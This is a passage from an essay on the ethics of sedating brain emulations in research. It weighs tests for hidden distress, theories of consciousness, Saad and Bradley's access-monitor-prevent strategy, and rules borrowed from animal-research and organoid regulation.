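These disagreements rarely affect hospital care. Salis and Brenna know of no setting where doctors block memory without treating pain, and they think that is right. Even someone who cares only about lasting effects has reasons to treat pain, because untreated surgical pain raises blood pressure and stress hormones, and it can slow healing and lead to chronic pain. The memory drug may also fail. The same consensus now covers newborns, and *Do we actually need to anesthetize the neonate* calls good pain relief "a basic human right."

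Many of these reasons disappear when a laboratory can restore an emulation from a snapshot:

| Reason to relieve the pain | Surgical patient | Emulation restored from a snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| It hurts at the time | Applies | Applies, if the emulation can feel pain |
| The subject wants it to stop | Applies | Applies, if the emulation has such desires |
| The subject may remember it | Applies | Does not apply |
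| It may damage the body or leave unconscious traces | Applies | Does not apply |
| The subject may dread it beforehand | Applies | Applies only if someone tells the emulation |

Doctors can therefore agree to relieve pain without agreeing on whether forgotten pain matters, but a laboratory that uses rollback cannot rely on the same agreement. Because rollback erases lasting effects, someone who thought only those effects counted would have no reason to give the emulation a painkiller. Someone unsure whether forgotten pain matters should still give one if it has no drawbacks, because there is some chance that it does matter.

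The views lead to different decisions when relieving pain has drawbacks. In surgery, more pain relief may mean more risk to the patient, since opioids can slow breathing and cause nausea. Salis and Brenna suggest that for short procedures doctors could give just enough painkiller to prevent damage to the body, then rely on a memory-blocking drug to make the patient forget any remaining pain. The patient gets a safer procedure in return for the pain and can agree to this beforehand. An emulated mouse in a pain experiment gets nothing in return. Relieving its pain might ruin the researchers' result, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much they think an hour of forgotten pain matters.

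## What would show that a sedated emulation is not suffering?

No test available now could prove that a sedated emulation feels nothing. A laboratory could still rule out most of the ways a sedative might hide distress, because researchers can do more with an emulation than an anesthesiologist can with a patient. They can leave one limb unsedated, wake the emulation at any moment, copy it, and record every simulated neuron. These methods can detect distress that affects behavior or memory. If an experience affects neither, the recording is the only evidence, and theories of consciousness disagree about how to interpret it.

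### A free paw

The isolated forearm technique would be easy to copy in an emulation. A programmer can keep a virtual sedative from affecting one limb by leaving that limb's motor neurons unchanged, so there is no need for a cuff that might leak. The emulated person could then follow the same commands as a surgical patient, including the request to squeeze twice if in pain.

A mouse would need training first. Researchers could teach the awake animal to press a lever with its right forepaw when it hears a high tone and to ignore a low one, then play both tones during the sedated procedure. The low tone is a control, like the nonsense statements that Lennertz and colleagues spoke to their patients. If the paw moves after both tones, the mouse may only be reacting to sound.

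A single patient's squeeze might be chance, but researchers can start two runs of an emulation from the same snapshot and play the high tone in one and the low tone in the other, so any difference between the runs comes from the tones. The response could still be an automatic habit, because the mouse would have practiced it many times.

A still paw is harder to interpret than a moving one. If the sedative acts on the whole brain, the signal has to cross sedated regions on its way from the ear to the paw. Freeing only the motor neurons from the sedative therefore tests whether it does more than paralyze the animal. Freeing the circuits for hearing and planning as well would make the test more sensitive, but might leave the brain more awake than in the real experiment.

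Researchers would also need to confirm that the paw can respond, as anesthetists do with a nerve monitor in surgery. They could paralyze the rest of the body without sedation and play the tones. This would put an awake mouse through paralysis, which frightened some human volunteers, so the check should be short and painless.

If the paw passes this check and then stays still in every sedated run, the laboratory needs 299 such runs to be 95% confident that the mouse would respond in fewer than 1% of procedures, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The runs have to differ in ways that matter, such as the individual mouse, its state at the start and the strength of the stimulus. Even then, they would not show whether the mouse was dreaming, or whether it was aware but unresponsive, like the volunteer who imagined playing tennis under propofol but did not squeeze a ball.

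### Waking the emulation

Researchers who woke volunteers from propofol and questioned them immediately heard reports of far more experiences than hospitals do when they question surgical patients later. This method should work even better on an emulation, because a programmer can remove a virtual sedative in one step. S-ketamine lingered in some men and left them too affected to interview, but no drug would linger in a simulated brain, though it might still take a while to return to normal.

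The researchers would first stop the procedure and repair the virtual body, so that the emulation does not wake with an open wound. If the emulation is of a person, they could then question it. If it is of a mouse, they could replay sounds from the procedure to see whether it freezes, or offer it sugar water to see whether it is interested. They should run these tests within minutes, since a bad mood can outlast the memory of its cause, though perhaps not by long.

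Reports on waking can be incomplete or invented, and some people recall dreams better than others. Nilsen and colleagues describe a ketamine study in which only people who often remembered dreams at home reported dreaming under the drug. An emulation of someone who seldom recalls dreams would therefore be a poor subject. Researchers could check its dream recall beforehand by waking it from ordinary sleep a few times.

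The test works only if the sedative does not impair memory. One way to check is to teach the emulation something harmless at a lower dose, while it still responds. If it has forgotten the lesson after waking, then its failure to remember anything from a higher dose does not show that it didn't suffer.

### Testing a copy

Waking the emulation would interrupt the experiment. Researchers could instead save a snapshot after, say, four minutes, load it on a second computer, and wake the copy while the original keeps running. What the copy remembers of those four minutes is evidence about the original, because they share that past. Doctors have weaker evidence, because they can only infer what one patient felt from what other patients, with different bodies and doses, have said.

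The copy might also suffer. It could wake frightened or in pain, and after questioning it the laboratory has to keep it running or delete it. Sandberg would consider deletion a small death. An emulated person might reasonably want to know that they are the copy, and to have a say in what happens next.

Whether the extra risk is worthwhile depends mostly on how many runs the laboratory plans. Suppose it plans 1,000 ten-minute runs, and there is a 10% chance that the sedative fails every time. The expected distress is 10% of 167 hours, or about 17 hours. The laboratory first does one pilot run and wakes ten copies, one from each minute of the run, for two minutes each. This adds at most half an hour of distress. If the pilot has a 60% chance of exposing a sedative that fails, and the laboratory cancels the experiment when it does, the expected distress from the 1,000 runs falls by about ten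 hours.

The same pilot would not be worthwhile for a single run, because it would prevent an expected 0.6 minutes of suffering and might cause 30. It would break even at about 50 planned runs, or fewer if the copies wake calmly. These probabilities are invented, but the comparison favors testing copies before any long series of experiments.

### Learning on and off

A laboratory that normally keeps an emulation's synapses fixed can run the procedure twice from the same snapshot, once with the learning rule on and once with it off. If the emulated mouse later avoids the test chamber only after the run with learning on, its calm after the other run resulted from the frozen synapses and is not evidence that the sedative worked.

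If the mouse does not avoid the chamber after either run, the sedative may have worked, or it may have blocked learning in another way, as midazolam does, that switching on a learning rule would not undo. Researchers could repeat the lower-dose check, pairing a place with something mildly unpleasant, such as a puff of air. If the mouse learns to avoid the chamber, that would not prove it had suffered, just as a learned aversion did not prove suffering in the fly model.

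The two runs would also not be identical, since changing synapses alter the activity that follows. Technical settings can alter activity too. Linssen and Koene explain that a simulation advances in discrete time steps, that halving the step roughly doubles the computation, and that numerical accuracy can strongly affect how a network behaves. A sedative that passes its tests in a coarse version of the model might not work in a finer one, so researchers should test it in the version they will use for the experiment.

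### Reading the record

Even in laboratory animals, researchers can record only part of a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put the limits at several thousand neurons for electrodes and about a million in the mouse cortex for calcium imaging, which follows activity through a fluorescent signal. An emulation has no such limit, because the program has to calculate the state of every simulated neuron at every time step. Linssen and Koene point out that simulation software already provides ways to read out those states.

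Storage is not a serious obstacle if researchers keep only the times at which neurons fire. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. If each fires five times a second and each firing takes eight bytes to store, a ten-minute procedure produces about 1.7 terabytes of data, which fits on one hard drive.

With this record, researchers could check things that are guesswork in a patient. They could see whether pain signals reached the cortex, whether the sedative held when the stimulus arrived, and whether the brain was busy while the body lay still. To say whether any of that activity was an experience, they need a theory of consciousness. Four prominent ones would send them looking for different things:

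- **Global workspace theory.** Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, such as those for memory, planning and speech. Researchers would look for a pain signal that suddenly spreads beyond the areas that first receive it and keeps itself going.
- **Higher-order theories.** A pain is conscious when the brain also represents itself as being in pain. Researchers would need to find that second representation, and nobody knows what it would look like in a mouse, or whether mice have it.
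- **Recurrent processing theory.** A sensation becomes conscious when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Loops within the sensory areas may be enough, even if the animal could never act on the sensation.
- **Integrated information theory.** Consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. In an emulation the physical parts are transistors, and supporters of the theory hold that an ordinary digital computer has almost none of the required integration, whatever program it runs. The emulation would not be conscious however its simulated neurons behaved. Special chips with physical circuits wired like neurons might be different.

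The disagreement matters most for light sedation:

| Theory | Pain signals spread across the brain, but the body cannot move | Pain signals loop within the sensory areas and go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Felt | Not felt |
| Higher-order | Felt if the brain represents itself as in pain | Probably not felt |
| Recurrent processing | Felt | Possibly felt |
| Integrated information, ordinary computer | Not felt | Not felt |

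A cautious laboratory could raise the dose until even the local loops stopped, which would also prevent a broadcast. That would satisfy most supporters of the first three theories, but the laboratory could not then run any experiment that needs the loops. Integrated information theory is reassuring only in proportion to a person's confidence in it. Someone who gives it a 30% chance of being right, and would otherwise put the risk of distress at 10%, should lower that estimate to 7%.

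Doctors have already had to judge a piece of brain that can neither act nor report. In a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe childhood epilepsy, surgeons disconnect a large part of the cortex from the rest of the brain but leave it alive in the skull. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared EEG recordings of 10 awake children before and after this surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of a hemisphere in the other three. Afterward, the isolated cortex produced the slow waves of deep sleep, while the EEG from the other side looked awake. In the isolated cortex, EEG power fell with frequency at a rate similar to that seen under deep anesthesia.

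Colombo and colleagues conclude, provisionally, that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. They are right to be cautious, because people woken from deep sleep, which also has slow waves, sometimes report dreams. In an earlier fMRI study of two children, a classifier matched the isolated side to patients in a minimally conscious state, suggesting some awareness. The slow waves seem to be better evidence, because the networks that fMRI detects can also persist in coma. An emulation with similar slow waves would be less worrying than one whose activity looked awake, provided that the emulation was accurate enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

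Researchers could also train a program to recognize distress in an awake emulation, then apply it to the sedated one. Nilsen and colleagues discuss this approach for people, whose dreams and perceptions scientists can partly decode from brain activity. They warn that nobody can validate such a program in states where people give no reports, and that the activity it decodes may not be conscious. To train the program, researchers would also have to distress the awake emulation.

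### Where the tests overlap

Each test misses some kinds of failure, and the record is the only evidence for the hardest kind:

| Possible state of the sedated emulation | Free paw | Waking and questioning | Later behavior, learning on | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake and paralyzed, with memory working | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | Probably detects it |
| Awake and paralyzed, forming no memories | Detects it | May find a lingering mood | Detects it only if frozen synapses caused the amnesia | Probably detects it |
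| Aware but unable to respond | Misses it | Detects it if memory works | Detects it if memory works | Probably detects it |
| Having a nightmare with the senses cut off | Misses it | Detects it if memory works | Probably misses it | Depends on the theory |
| In faint or brief pain that affects neither memory nor action | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Depends on the theory |

Passing several tests is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the chance of distress is 10% beforehand and each of three tests would detect 60% of cases. If the tests miss different cases independently, all three miss only 6.4% of cases, and passing all three cuts the chance of distress to about 0.7%. If they all miss the same cases, the second and third tests add nothing, and the chance falls only to about 4.3%. The real figure would lie between the two, probably nearer to 4.3% for any sedative that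 also impairs memory.

### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley, the philosophers who wrote *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, have proposed a way to learn about a digital mind's experience without first choosing a theory of consciousness. Their strategy has three parts:

1. **Access.** Create an advanced digital system only if a series of small changes could turn a normal human brain into it while keeping the same fine-grained organization.
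2. **Monitor.** Track which states the system enters.
3. **Prevent.** Keep it out of any state that goes with suffering in humans.

The first part relies on David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument. In this thought experiment, scientists replace the neurons of someone looking at a red apple, one at a time, with chips that do the same job, so the person's behavior never changes. If the final, all-chip brain saw the apple as green, then two brains somewhere in the series, differing in no more than a tenth of their parts, would have to see sharply different colors. By switching between those two brains, the scientists could make the apple look red, then green, then red again while the person insisted that nothing was happening. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a normal, rational person could miss such a change, so they conclude that the final brain's experience must be similar to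 the original's, though perhaps not identical.

This would be valuable for an awake human emulation, because evidence about when people suffer would apply to it too. Saad and Bradley acknowledge that their argument conflicts with integrated information theory, which allows experience to disappear as chips replace neurons, but they reject that theory on other grounds as well.

Sedation is a much harder case for them. In its basic form, their strategy would not cover an emulation whose pain center a programmer had deleted, because it would no longer match a normal human. They suggest relaxing the strategy to include people who have taken drugs such as morphine or ketamine, so that evidence about real morphine could also apply to a virtual copy. But the argument works only if the subject would notice a change in experience. An alert person on morphine would notice the apple changing color. Someone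 deeply sedated with propofol might not notice anything, so it would not be surprising if an emulated copy's experience differed from the person's. The argument is therefore much stronger for a virtual painkiller given to an alert emulation than for a virtual sedative.

A faithful copy would also reproduce the original drug's failures. Virtual midazolam would probably leave pain mostly intact, as the real drug did in volunteers. The third part of the strategy also assumes that scientists can identify the states in which humans suffer, including states that do not show in behavior, but they cannot yet do this reliably in sedated people.

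Saad and Bradley leave animals for later work, so their strategy does not yet cover an emulated mouse. A version that started from a living mouse would show at most that the copy's feelings were similar to the mouse's, and researchers would still have to determine what the mouse felt.

They also suggest lowering the chance that a digital system is conscious by depriving it of features that leading theories treat as necessary, such as a global workspace. This resembles the cautious dose that stops the local loops. They warn that it could backfire, because a system without a workspace might be less likely to be conscious but more likely to have its goals frustrated. Depriving an already conscious system of consciousness might also be bad for it, as death is. A temporary sedative avoids the second problem, as long as the laboratory lets the emulation wake.

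### Has emulation made suffering measurable?

*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint posted the day after Eon Systems published the technical account of its fly, makes the bolder claim that a complete connectome driving a virtual body moves digital suffering "from philosophy to empirical measurement". As evidence, it cites three experiments on genetically altered mice, from which it concludes that a brain's tendency to suffer depends on how it became intelligent, not on intelligence itself. It uses "mousing" to mean creating, merely as an instrument, something that can suffer, without taking responsibility for what its existence is like.

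The name describes a real wrong, but the claim about measurement is much too strong. Eon's fly is crude, and the mouse experiments, if the preprint's interpretation is correct, show how living animals differ. They cannot show whether an emulated copy of any of those animals would feel anything. Scientists infer a living mouse's distress from its behavior and physiology, so any judgment of an emulation based on that standard is uncertain too. Emulation does let us measure all of a brain's activity, which would help a great deal if we already knew which activity is distressing.

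### Rules a laboratory could borrow

Article 14 of EU Directive 2010/63, which governs animal research, forbids giving animals "any drug to stop or restrict their showing pain" without adequate anesthesia or pain relief. *Chapter III Procedures* requires anyone who uses such a drug to justify it scientifically and give details of the anesthetic or painkiller. Researchers must also act to minimize the animal's suffering as soon as the procedure has served its purpose.

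Applied to emulations, the first rule would forbid a laboratory from cutting an emulation's motor output or freezing its synapses during a painful procedure unless it had separate evidence that the sedative worked. Showing that the sedation is "adequate" would be difficult, because a virtual sedative has no history like the long experience veterinarians have with a drug in a given species. Its adequacy would have to be judged by tests like the free paw and the woken copy.

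The directive protects live animals and does not mention emulations. Its preamble, available on EUR-Lex, extends protection to mammal fetuses in the last third of development because of evidence that they risk feeling pain. Lawmakers have therefore been willing to act on a risk. The preamble also encourages researchers to replace live animals with other methods. A laboratory that switched from mice to accurate mouse emulations would be following that advice, but the directive would no longer cover its work.

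The directive's limits on reusing an animal would not work for emulations. Broadly, a researcher may use an animal again only if its earlier procedures were not severe and it has fully recovered. An emulation restored from a snapshot would meet the recovery condition however many times it had been run. A better rule would count the total simulated time that all runs and copies spend in procedures, and require a new justification when that total exceeds a set limit.

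Laboratories should also decide in advance what will make them stop a run. They have to schedule checks in simulated time, because a fast emulation could be in distress for days of its own life before a technician noticed. They lose little by stopping a run, so they can set a threshold sensitive enough to allow many false alarms. Because tuning can favor a sedative that passes the tests without preventing suffering, researchers should keep at least one test out of the tuning and use it afterward as a check.

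The nearest official guidance concerns neural organoids, lentil-sized balls of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. The ethics and policy chapters of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) do not discuss sedation or pain relief. The council judges that today's organoids are too simple to need legal protection, but it wants institutions to log every project and experts to agree on markers of possible sentience that would trigger closer ethical review. It lists attempts to reproduce pain responses among the relevant factors. Scientists have already joined four organoids to model the pathway that carries touch and pain signals to the cortex. China's 2025 organoid guidelines go further and call for several methods of monitoring for emerging consciousness, including EEG. According to the Nuffield Council, the Chinese guidelines set no numerical thresholds.

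A log is weak protection if its contents might embarrass the people who keep it. It should record every run, halt, copy and change of dose, including abandoned runs, and outsiders should be able to read it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that protecting emulations, humanlike or animal-like, depends more on designing good institutions than on individual ethics, and that several competing overseers would do better than a single central one. A laboratory could choose the most lenient overseer, so it would be safer if any of them could inspect any laboratory. An inspector could then pick a run and a minute at random, and wake a copy from that moment without warning the researchers.
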